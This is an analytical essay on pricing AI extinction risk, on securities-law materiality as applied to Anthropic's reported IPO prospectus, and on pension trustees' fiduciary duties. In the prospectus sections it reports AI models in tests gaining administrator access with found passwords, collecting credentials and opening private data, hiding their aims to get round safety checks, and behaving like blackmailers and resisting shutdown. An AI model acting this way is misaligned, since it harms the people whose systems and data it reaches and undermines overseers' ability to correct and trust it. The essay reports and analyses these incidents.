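Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk varies widely with the assumptions. Klement, who summarised the paper for investors, puts it at 5.9% of GDP a year if the spending removes a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their descendants.

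Society might instead slow AI down or stop it. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs faster growth against the danger. In a simple version of the problem, a planner who acts for everyone should keep using AI as long as

growth rate > extinction hazard × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and v starts at 6. The planner should stop when v reaches 10. With a γ of 1, that takes 40 years. People would be about 55 times richer by then, but would have run a one in three chance of extinction on the way. With a γ of 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Each further gain in wealth matters less to people who are already rich, while they have more to lose by dying.

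Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, if advanced AI would take over the main decisions. Without it, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. They get these limits when the planner discounts the future at 3% a year:

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 5% | AI raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | any risk short of certainty |
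| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5, which gives a limit of 0.28% in the optimistic growth case. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) Even with a γ of 1 and 30% growth, their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

The limit falls from 45% to 0.001% as γ goes from 1 to 2, so these figures are far too sensitive to γ to use as precise targets. Growiec and Prettner advise caution because economists estimate γ from ordinary choices about money, and it may not describe how people feel about extinction. The direction is more reliable, since Barro notes that finance researchers usually put γ between about 2 and 5, where the planner would accept almost no risk.

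None of this implies that an investor should buy or sell anything. The planner pays to make extinction less likely, whereas a fund that sells one share and buys another normally leaves the danger unchanged. If a fund did pay for prevention, most of the benefit would go to people outside it. Suppose a fund with 100,000 members spends $1 million on a campaign that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Across 8 billion people, that saves eight lives on average, worth $80 million at Jones's price. The members' share is worth only $1,000, which is the value of their lives and not a return on their investments.

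An investor could still make money by predicting that governments will take such advice. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, and companies that test or secure AI systems might receive part of it. But Jones calculates what governments should spend, and their actual spending may be very different. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

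## Applying the legal test of materiality: the Anthropic prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public has to decide what to tell buyers about a danger even when people disagree about how likely it is. In the United States, it must disclose what is material, and two Supreme Court cases explain what "material" means for an event that may never happen.

### Two cases about missing facts

The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and proposed to take over the rest. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document used to seek shareholders' approval left out facts about how much control National already had. A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this was too low a standard and required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable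 shareholder would consider it important". It said that the missing fact should significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the manufacturer Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price that the merger brought. The Court held that judges should weigh both the probability of an uncertain event and its magnitude for the company. Judges could estimate the probability of a merger from evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. The Court also quoted an earlier judge, who wrote that being bought out is the most important event in a small company's life, "its death", so news of it can become material while the deal is still quite unlikely.

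### A one in ten chance of losing $83

Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each. A buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years has an expected loss of $8.30 a share. This assumes the company pays no dividends in those ten years, since any dividends would reduce the loss a little. For the whole company, valued at $1.5 trillion, the expected loss is $150 billion.

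The figure is $4.15 a share at the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and 10 cents at the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%. Accountants often start by treating an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts as immaterial. By this rough standard $8.30 is material and 10 cents isn't, although the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, warned in 1999 against relying on the 5% figure alone.

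The buyer can't lose more than $83, however terrible the disaster. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of any catastrophe is therefore an expected loss of far less than a cent, so the test avoids Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates the decision.

Buying a water company's shares instead wouldn't avoid the loss, because extinction would make those worthless too. But the buyer might decide to spend the $83 rather than invest it, and the legal test covers the decision whether to invest at all. Information can therefore be legally material even if it gives no reason to choose one share over another.

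If the $8.30 figure were enough to establish materiality, the water company would also have to warn its shareholders about extinction by AI. Nobody expects it to, and the SEC discourages companies from listing generic risks that any business could list. Anthropic differs because it makes the technology and knows things about it that neither buyers nor the water company know, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. If those test results would raise a reasonable buyer's estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%, the change would be worth $7.47 a share.

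A defence lawyer would have a better argument that the warning added little to the "total mix" of information already available to investors. By late October, anyone following the news had heard that Hubinger put the danger above 10%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) had reported the key words of the warning on 29 September, four weeks before the prospectus became public. If Anthropic had then left the warning out, a judge might have found that buyers lost nothing by the omission. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so whether extinction risk is legally material is unsettled.

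### Why companies warn about nearly everything

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. In 2020 the SEC changed the standard from "most significant" factors to "material" ones, partly to shorten the lists, and required companies to add a summary if the list runs past 15 pages.

Companies keep writing long lists of risks because of section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains a false or misleading statement of a material fact, or leaves out a material fact it should have included. They don't have to prove anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

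Buyers can claim the amount by which the share price has fallen below what they paid (counting no more than the offer price), minus any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. If Anthropic's shares fell to $53 because a serious omission came to light, the claim could reach $30 a share. On the 980 million shares in the main offering, that would be $29.4 billion, compared with almost nothing for adding a paragraph of warning.

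Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. A company going public must rely instead on a judge-made doctrine that a forecast is less likely to mislead if specific warnings accompany it, which gives the company another reason to add warnings. Justice Thurgood Marshall foresaw this in *TSC*, where he worried that managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

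A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook partly on this ground. Facebook had warned that misuse of users' data could harm its business when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

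Nobody could bring any of these claims after human extinction. Lawyers who draft a warning about extinction are protecting the company in futures where people survive, for example against shareholders who sue after an AI-enabled attack and say the company hid how dangerous its models were.

### The sentence about humanity

The most quoted sentence in Anthropic's prospectus reports concerns that "sufficiently advanced" AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says these concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", and also mentions regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints the sentence in full.

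The warning has two conditions. The first is that people fail to develop and run the systems with "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". The second, introduced by "particularly", is that somebody misuses, copies or weaponises the systems, or lets them act with great autonomy. Some press accounts dropped the first condition, which made the warning sound more definite than it was.

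Anthropic gave no probability or date in the sentence, and it attributed the concern to some people in the company, not to the company as a whole. Under *Basic*, a buyer needs some idea of the probability, which here depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards will be good enough. Anthropic's other warnings are more informative on this point.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company admits its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The models might also work too fast for human reviewers. According to Nolan, Anthropic told buyers that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at getting round some safety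 techniques, partly by hiding their aims. Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These statements give a buyer good reason to doubt that the first condition in the famous sentence, adequate safeguards, will be met.

Some of the disclosures concern events that have already happened, which is where Facebook's disclosures went wrong. Mills lists four Anthropic models that got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic added that it found no evidence in these incidents that models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In other tests, models behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

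### From catastrophe to reputational harm

Most of Anthropic's warnings about dangerous AI end by naming a harm to its business. The table pairs several dangers with these harms. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and Nolan quote or describe the warnings.

| Danger | Cost to the business |
|---|---|
| Models improve too fast for adequate safety measures | Safety incidents, government intervention, harm to reputation |
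| Serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI | Damage to the whole industry's reputation, public backlash, sweeping regulation |
| AI research outruns the company's ability to evaluate new models | Unspecified harm to the business |
| Catastrophic AI-related incident | Losses possibly too large for the entire insurance industry |
| Dispute with the US military | Harm to reputation, delayed or lost sales, extra contractual demands |

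A prospectus describes what could hurt the investment, so its drafters have to explain how a disaster would cause a loss for shareholders. They can do so only for futures in which regulators, customers and courts still exist. Extinction needs no such explanation because the loss is total, which leaves drafters little to say about it beyond the 61 words. The prospectus's wording is therefore not proof that Anthropic considers AI catastrophe a reputational problem.

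The second row matters most to anyone comparing developers. If an accident at one company leads to regulation of all of them, an investor gains less from choosing the most careful one. Choosing a rival over Anthropic wouldn't reduce this risk much either.

The insurance warning also concerns lesser catastrophes. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's current policies may not give "sufficient coverage". *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Such a promise could use up everything the company owns. The article also reports that insurance for the company's directors and officers was becoming more expensive. An analyst can use these ordinary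 balance-sheet facts without having any opinion on extinction.

### How the filing compares with others

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words by Mills's count. Among the technology offerings in the comparison, the next longest are those of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, at 50,400 words, while Meta's run to 15,600. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic (about 28%) and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also competes in AI (at most 15%). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the list "unusually exhaustive".

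The length has little to do with extinction, since the central sentence on it makes up less than a thousandth of the words. Much of the rest covers familiar risks such as losing staff, running short of computing power and depending on a few large customers. The difference from other companies' offerings is clearer in the content. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to include existential warnings of this kind in an offering.

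OpenAI's prospectus will make a better comparison, because the two companies sell similar products. Lawyers were already working on both listings when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how they would phrase a risk factor about ending civilisation. If OpenAI's lawyers use nearly the same words as Anthropic's, the risk factor will start to look like standard drafting, and investors will learn less from it. Differences in the incidents and test results that each company reports would be much more useful.

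### Played down, boilerplate or promotion

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, thinks Anthropic said too little about existential risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the prospectus mentions it only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treats aligning its models as a mostly ordinary engineering matter. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

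The passive phrase "concerns have been raised" lets a company report a fear without saying how far its managers share it. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, even an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. A shareholder could try to extend that reasoning and argue that reporting other people's concerns hid a stronger concern among the company's leaders. The argument would be hard to win, because Amodei had been giving his own high estimates of the risk in public for years.

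Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic intends to have AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. So the company tells investors that the same process is necessary for its success and threatens its control over its models. Investors can't assume that good management could remove the danger without hurting growth.

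It is also unclear how much growth Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz concludes that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Yet Direct Message News reports that on the first day of trading Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. A long delay would be expensive given the company's spending commitments, mostly for computing power, which Mills estimates at $750 billion and Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, at nearly $900 billion. Whether Amodei would stop for safety's sake is therefore a material question by any standard.

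Mowshowitz also describes prospectuses in general as mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the parts that matter deserve attention. The founders' letter to shareholders presents Anthropic as a company created largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, and Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the filing, Senator Bernie Moreno had complained of Amodei's "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing".

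The State of AI offers a partial defence. It contrasts Anthropic's earlier warnings, which carried little risk for the company, with risk factors, which management states under legal liability. The contrast holds for what Anthropic discloses as fact, because the company could be sued if it had invented or understated the break-ins. But liability does little to discourage gloomy predictions, because investors don't sue over a predicted disaster that doesn't happen. The sentence about existential risk is therefore weak evidence of what the managers believe, while the list of incidents is much stronger evidence of how the models behave.

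### Senator Warren's questions

On 27 October, the day after Anthropic published the prospectus, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Amodei four pages of questions and asked for answers by 3 November. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reports that Warren asked how Anthropic could ensure that its technology doesn't become an existential threat. She argued that these dangers needed closer examination before the stock market became tied to them.

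*Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that many of her questions were about money. She asked about spending that Anthropic can't cancel, its dealings with large technology companies, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She also asked how raising money from the public would affect the safety risks. Three House Democrats wrote separately to Anthropic and four other companies the same day, asking for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or got past safeguards. They also asked to be told of any new incident within 48 hours, or 24 if it involved critical infrastructure.

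The information sought in the House request would probably be more useful to an investor than an assurance about humanity, because an analyst can track the number of incidents over time. Neither letter was legally binding. Warren's deadline passed, the sale went ahead, and on 18 November she complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the potential threat to Americans' retirements.

Scherer wanted the SEC to stop the sale, citing the commitments and the lack of a formal audit of the company's 2026 results. The SEC can suspend an offering if the registration statement is false or leaves out something material, but it has no general power to refuse one because the product is dangerous or the price is unreasonable. Once Anthropic had disclosed the danger adequately, US securities law left buyers to decide whether to invest, although most of the people who would die in a catastrophe own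 no shares in the company.

### The European test

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering what could go wrong for people other than investors. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive comes closest to this. Under its double materiality test, a company must report a subject if it is material either financially or because of the company's effects on the world.

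For the financial half, companies consider the likelihood and size of the effect on their own business, much as US judges do under *Basic*. For the other half, they judge how severe a harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could repair it. They also consider likelihood, but severity takes precedence for possible harms to human rights. A 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of $150 billion for Anthropic's shareholders. In a world of 8 billion people, it also means 800 million expected deaths, which the financial calculation leaves out.

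The European standards have no separate topic for AI catastrophe, so a company that accepted its products might cause extinction would have to add one itself. A company that considered the scenario baseless could leave it out, and an auditor would have little to check that judgement against.

The law also covers far fewer companies than originally planned. It was due to cover about 50,000, including most businesses with more than 250 employees. In April 2025 the EU postponed the start for companies that had not yet begun reporting. In February 2026 it limited the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The law still requires double materiality, but most of the companies that would have had to apply it no longer do.

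A non-European parent company has to report if its EU sales exceed €450 million in each of two consecutive years and it has an EU subsidiary or branch with a turnover above €200 million. The first such reports will cover 2028. Anthropic could easily meet the sales threshold. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and at that pace it would need only 1% of its annual revenue to come from the EU. These reports concentrate on effects on people and the environment, so Anthropic might have to publish information about those effects in Europe that US law lets it leave out.

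Anthropic has a smaller duty of this kind in the United States. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that purpose. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require it.

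## Deciding what fiduciary duty permits or requires

US securities law left buyers to judge Anthropic's warning for themselves. Many were investing other people's money, and the law also governs how such investors decide. Trustees have two main duties. The duty of care, which American pension lawyers call prudence, concerns how a trustee reaches a decision. A trustee who buys a company's bonds without looking at its finances breaches this duty, even if the company repays them in full. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests the trustee serves. A trustee who studies the same bonds carefully but buys them because a relative runs the company breaches the duty of loyalty, though not the duty of care.

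Judges assess prudence by what a trustee knew or should have found out at the time. A trustee who investigated AI risk and kept the shares for good reasons wouldn't be liable just because they later crashed. But a trustee could breach the duty of care by ignoring a serious danger, or the duty of loyalty by acting on a private conviction about AI.

### The American pension rules

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector workplace pensions in the US. *Spence v. American Airlines* (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026) sets out its two standards. A fiduciary must act with the care and skill of a prudent person "familiar with such matters", and must act solely in the interest of the plan's members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying the plan's costs.

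In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the "benefits" a trustee must pursue under ERISA are financial ones, such as retirement income. The case was about employees' shares in their own bank, but under its definition a trustee can't spend a pension plan's money on reducing extinction risk just because staying alive is good for the plan's members. A trustee who wants to act on AI risk has to show how it affects the members' pensions.

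The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has repeatedly changed its rule on ESG factors. In 2020, the first Trump administration issued a rule requiring fiduciaries to focus on financial factors. The Biden administration replaced it with the Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022), which took effect on 30 January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on Selecting Private-Sector Pension Plan Investments* (2026). Under the 2022 rule, fiduciaries may consider the economic effects of ESG factors that they reasonably judge relevant to risk and return, according to Roll Call's *Labor Department finds compromise in ESG investment rule* (2022).

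On 23 November 2026 the Department proposed to rewrite the rule again. Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, reports that the proposal would delete the explicit mention of ESG factors and two provisions that helped ESG funds. One lets a fiduciary use other benefits to choose between financially indistinguishable investments, and the other lets employers consider workers' wishes when choosing a plan's funds. The proposal would also apply the loyalty standard to shareholder votes and engagement. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2022 rule is still in force.

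Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, describes the proposal as prohibiting retirement plans from considering ESG factors. The reported changes don't go quite that far, because a fiduciary could still consider anything that affects risk and return, though officials expect ESG funds to pass that test "very rarely". The shareholder group As You Sow objects to the change in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026). For AI, the practical difference may be small. A trustee who estimates what a forced halt to AI development would cost the fund is doing ordinary risk analysis under either version, but under the new one a trustee could no longer break a tie between two funds by choosing the one that avoids reckless developers.

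A separate rule makes decisions about which funds to offer easier to defend. In March, the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) proposed a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects anyone who follows them. According to Manifest's *From Prudence and Loyalty to Maximum Discretion* (2026), a fiduciary who considers six factors is presumed to have made a reasonable judgment. The Department released the final rule in early December, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds DOL Final Rule on Retirement Plan Investments* (2026) praised its "asset-neutral approach". If the final rule keeps the structure proposed in March, a fiduciary could get this protection without separately investigating AI safety.

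Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) reports that in April the Department told its investigators to concentrate on disloyalty, including the pursuit of "ESG objectives", and generally not to second-guess a fiduciary's process. A trustee who never asks about AI is therefore less likely to face enforcement action than one who campaigns against it, though members can still sue either.

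### What happened to American Airlines

Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the airline and its benefits committee over BlackRock's use of its shareholder votes to promote ESG goals. BlackRock managed money in the airline's retirement plans and was also one of its largest shareholders. As of spring 2026, Martin and colleagues knew of no other court that had ruled in substance on ESG investing under ERISA.

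In January 2025 the judge, Reed O'Connor, found that the airline had been disloyal. It had let its ties to BlackRock and its own climate goals influence how it ran the plans, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*. PLANSPONSOR's *American Airlines Failed to Protect Workers’ 401(k)s in ESG Case* quotes his view that a fiduciary can't pursue a non-financial interest "no matter how noble it might view the aim".

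But Spence lost the claim about prudence. O'Connor called this a "shocking result", but felt bound to reach it because the airline had followed prevailing industry practice. Spence also failed to prove that the plans had lost money, so the court awarded no damages. In September 2025 it issued a permanent injunction that bars voting and engagement on the plans' behalf for non-financial ends. In February 2026 it refused to reconsider, and awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million.

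One trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the facts are common enough to worry other employers. Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* quotes ERISA lawyer Joshua Lichtenstein as saying that working with a manager that has made ESG-aligned statements is "not a rare fact pattern".

The injunction still allows votes meant to maximise long-term returns. The airline's managers could presumably vote for better security at an AI developer if they could explain how a break-in would cost the plans money. The same vote would violate the injunction if they recorded saving humanity as their only reason.

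### State laws against ESG investing

State law matters more for state and local government pension funds, because ERISA doesn't cover them. Most of the laws in Morgan Lewis' survey would affect AI decisions only indirectly. Texas, for example, keeps a list of financial companies that boycott energy companies and generally bars its public bodies from investing in or hiring them. A federal judge struck the law down in February 2026, but on 29 May an appeals court let Texas enforce it while the appeal continues. Refusing to own AI developers wouldn't put a fund manager on the list, because that isn't an energy boycott. Tennessee's new law is broader, since it requires those who serve the state's public investment funds to base investment decisions and voting recommendations on financial factors, whatever the subject.

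Under an anti-ESG law, Oklahoma officials blacklisted companies that controlled more than 60% of the public employees' retirement money. Pensioners challenged the law on grounds of loyalty, and in April 2026 the state's Supreme Court held it unconstitutional as applied to their pension system, because the system must serve its members' interests alone. Political aims can conflict with the duty of loyalty whether they come from a legislature or a trustee.

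### The British rules

In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), trustees appointed by the National Union of Mineworkers refused to approve investments overseas or in energy sources that competed with coal. The High Court held that they had to act in the best interests of the pension scheme's members, which normally means their best financial interests. British trustees now have somewhat more freedom than the trustees in that case had, and probably more than American trustees have.

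The usual starting point is the Law Commission's *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries* (2014), which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Commission concluded that trustees should take account of anything financially material, whether or not it is labelled ESG. They may also act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think that members would share it and the decision doesn't risk significant financial harm to the fund. This test is the Commission's interpretation of the law, not statute.

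The first condition may be hard to meet. Nearly every member opposes human extinction, but members may disagree sharply about whether AI threatens it, and the Commission thought trustees should be wary of acting on controversial views. Even if members agreed, the second condition would allow only some actions. A large scheme could spend a little on engagement without significant financial harm, but selling every share that depends on AI could cost it far more.

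Charity trustees have wider powers than pension trustees. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two charities with environmental aims wanted to exclude investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, which ruled out more than half of listed companies. The High Court allowed this because the trustees had weighed the conflict with their charities' purposes against the possible financial cost. By the same reasoning, a charity set up to prevent global catastrophes could probably refuse to invest in AI developers. Pension trustees can't use that argument because a pension scheme's purpose is to pay pensions.

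The Financial Markets Law Committee, a group of lawyers that studies legal uncertainty in finance, published a paper on pension trustees and climate change in February 2024. The paper treated climate change as a potential financial factor even where trustees can't quantify it reliably. That reasoning supports discussing AI catastrophe at a trustees' meeting, but the paper isn't binding, and the data on climate change are far better than the data on AI catastrophe.

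Since October 2019, regulations have required pension schemes with at least 100 members to state their policy on financially material considerations, including ESG factors. In late 2025 the government said it would legislate for statutory guidance on trustees' investment duties, including how they should treat risks to the whole economy. Trustees should check whether this guidance is in force before relying on the older statements.

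### Whether failing to ask could be a breach

Angelo Calvello, writing in Institutional Investor, argues that the duty of care extends to risks that a prudent investor "should have known to ask about". He considers frontier AI safety foreseeable, material and unexamined, and concludes that failing to ask about it may breach the duty. He wants trustees to ask who checks a company's controls and who pays if they fail.

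Foreseeability is the easiest part to accept. After the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, no trustee could call another such incident unforeseeable. These incidents are weak evidence about extinction, but the frontier developers' own employees had petitioned for a slowdown, so a trustee can't say that nobody gave a warning.

Materiality is harder to judge because it depends on the fund. If a frontier developer makes up 0.1% of a fund and goes bankrupt, the direct loss is 0.1%. A fund with 30% of its money in AI-related shares could lose a fifth of its value in a forced halt. Calvello calls the danger demonstrably material, yet writes that asset owners needn't settle "how likely, how severe" it is. Nobody can judge whether a risk is material without at least a rough idea of its likelihood and severity.

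He could reply that asking is cheap. Suppose a $1 billion fund spends $20,000 on a review that might reveal a problem, and correcting the problem would save 1% of the fund, or $10 million. The review pays for itself if the chance of finding the problem is at least one in 500. Trustees can justify that expense without a precise probability of disaster, but they need some reason to think the answers could change a decision, and answers about extinction couldn't.

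Calvello offers little evidence that the risk is unexamined, beyond observing that few asset owners "appear" to be asking about it. A survey described on *The Responsibility of Investing*, a podcast from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, partly supports him. Chris Jurgens of the Omidyar Network, which funds work on responsible technology, reported that only 14% of venture investors rated their AI-risk capabilities as good, while 75% thought they were fairly strong on ESG. But those investors were rating themselves, and "AI risk" can mean biased software as easily as a model that escapes its makers' control.

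If Calvello is right that hardly anyone asks, his legal conclusion becomes harder to defend in the US. American Airlines won on prudence because it had done what other plans did, and a trustee who ignored frontier AI could use the same defense. The best counterargument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a shipping case in which tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be careless. That was a negligence case, and O'Connor didn't reason that way about pensions, but another judge might.

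A member who sued would also have to connect the silence to a loss. Morgan Lewis describes a closely similar case from March 2026, in which a member of a commercial real estate firm's retirement plan sued over a fund that allegedly ignored climate risk. The member claims this led to poor performance and higher fees. Somebody suing over AI in late 2026 would struggle to make the same claim, because Anthropic's value had risen after its incidents.

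Calvello's argument therefore works best as advice, and it doesn't establish a legal duty to investigate extinction risk. A trustee whose fund depends heavily on AI should ask about failures that could cost the fund money, and one who doesn't ask might one day have to explain why.

### The case for leaving existential risk alone

Many trustees would say that the whole subject is outside their job, and they can point out that nobody can check the published probabilities. Trustees often act on judgments that can't be checked, such as whether China will invade Taiwan, but normally because the answer might change what they own. The probability of extinction doesn't change which shares they should hold, so their objection is valid for that decision even if the danger is very real. It isn't valid for lesser catastrophes, which could change which shares they should hold.

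Another objection is that preventing disasters is the government's job. The shareholder campaign group Majority Action takes the opposite view, according to Torrico's *How to Responsibly Address AI in Your Portfolio*. It argues that US regulation is too weak and that investors have become a last line of defence. Even if regulation is too weak, that doesn't give trustees any new power over their members' money. Trustees may still ask a government for better rules if those rules would protect the fund, just as investors have long lobbied for honest company accounts.

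Some also worry that this is unfair to today's pensioners, who would pay for safety that mostly benefits people who retire decades from now. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the cost. If a $500 billion fund spends $2 million on engagement, a member with $100,000 in it pays 40 cents. If the fund instead sells AI shares that made up 30% of its holdings, and they beat its other investments by 5 percentage points the next year, the same member ends up $1,500 worse off. An 80-year-old could reasonably object to losing $1,500, but hardly to paying 40 cents.

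The most serious objection is that trustees may use other people's money to act on their own beliefs. The miners' union trustees sincerely thought they were protecting their members' livelihoods, and they still lost in court. A trustee frightened by AI could make the same mistake, and so could one who invests heavily in AI shares out of excitement about the technology, though that is not usually called ESG. In both cases it helps to ask whether a trustee with no strong feelings about AI could have made the same choice from the same financial evidence.

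### The universal owner's sum

A universal owner can't escape risks to the whole economy by selling individual companies. On the PRI podcast, Michael Yamoah of EOS at Federated Hermes, which represents large investors in talks with companies, said that AI would affect such an owner's portfolio "one way or the other". Majority Action likewise argues that investors can't diversify away these risks, so they have to reduce them. Both were thinking mainly of harms that leave markets working, and the calculation below also assumes that some people survive.

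Suppose a $500 billion fund would lose 30% of its value in an AI catastrophe, or $150 billion. It considers spending $2 million on engagement. The spending breaks even if

reduction in probability = $2 million ÷ $150 billion ≈ 0.0013 percentage points

or about one chance in 75,000. If the fund thinks the danger is 2%, it needs to lower it only to 1.9987%.

No fund could show that it had lowered the danger by this much, because nobody can measure the probability to within a whole percentage point, let alone a thousandth of one. It helps to estimate separately the chance that the engagement changes how a developer behaves and how much that change would lower the danger. If the chance is 1%, the change has to lower the danger by about 0.13 percentage points. Trustees can find some evidence on the chance from past campaigns, and can at least ask experts about the size of the reduction.

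Engagement could also make things worse, for instance by slowing a careful developer while a reckless one catches up. Suppose it will either lower or raise the danger by 0.01 percentage points. If it has a 60% chance of helping, the expected reduction is 0.002 points and the spending is worthwhile. At 55%, the expected reduction falls to 0.001 points, which is too little to justify the spending. The decision therefore depends on how much better than chance the trustees are at telling good demands from bad ones.

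Other investors would benefit without paying. This is less of a problem for a very large fund, because its own $150 billion justifies the cost even if nobody else contributes. It matters much more for a $5 billion fund, which would need to lower the danger by 0.13 percentage points to justify spending $2 million alone. Ten $500 billion funds could split the cost at $200,000 each, but each would prefer the others to pay. If the other nine will run the same campaign anyway, the tenth fund's money may achieve nothing.

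Lost AI profits could cost the fund far more than the campaign. If 30% of the fund is in AI shares, and the safety measures it wins reduce their value by 1%, it loses $1.5 billion. With a 1% chance of success, the measures would now have to lower the danger by about 1.13 percentage points, which is more than half of a 2% risk. A fund with only 10% in AI shares would need a reduction of about 0.47 points. Slower AI could also delay savings at the banks and retailers the fund owns. But some measures, such as better security during tests, might cost a developer very little and spare it a lawsuit.

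The universal-owner argument is therefore arithmetically sound, but it gives trustees much more reason to look for cheap, plausible safety measures than to demand a general slowdown. It would also be awkward to use in court, because the *Spence* injunction requires managers to certify that they pursue objectives based on "provable financial performance", and nobody can prove the gain from preventing a catastrophe.

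### What trustees may, must and must not do

The table applies the rules to some decisions that trustees might face. The British column assumes a pension scheme rather than a charity.

| Decision | US plan under ERISA | British pension scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the fund's loss from a forced halt or a major AI accident | Yes, and necessary if the loss could be large | Yes, and necessary if the loss could be large |
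| Press a developer for better security in order to protect returns | Yes, with a record of the financial reasons | Yes |
| Sell AI shares because their price is too high for their risk | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for a campaign purely to save lives | No | Perhaps, if members would agree and the cost is very small |
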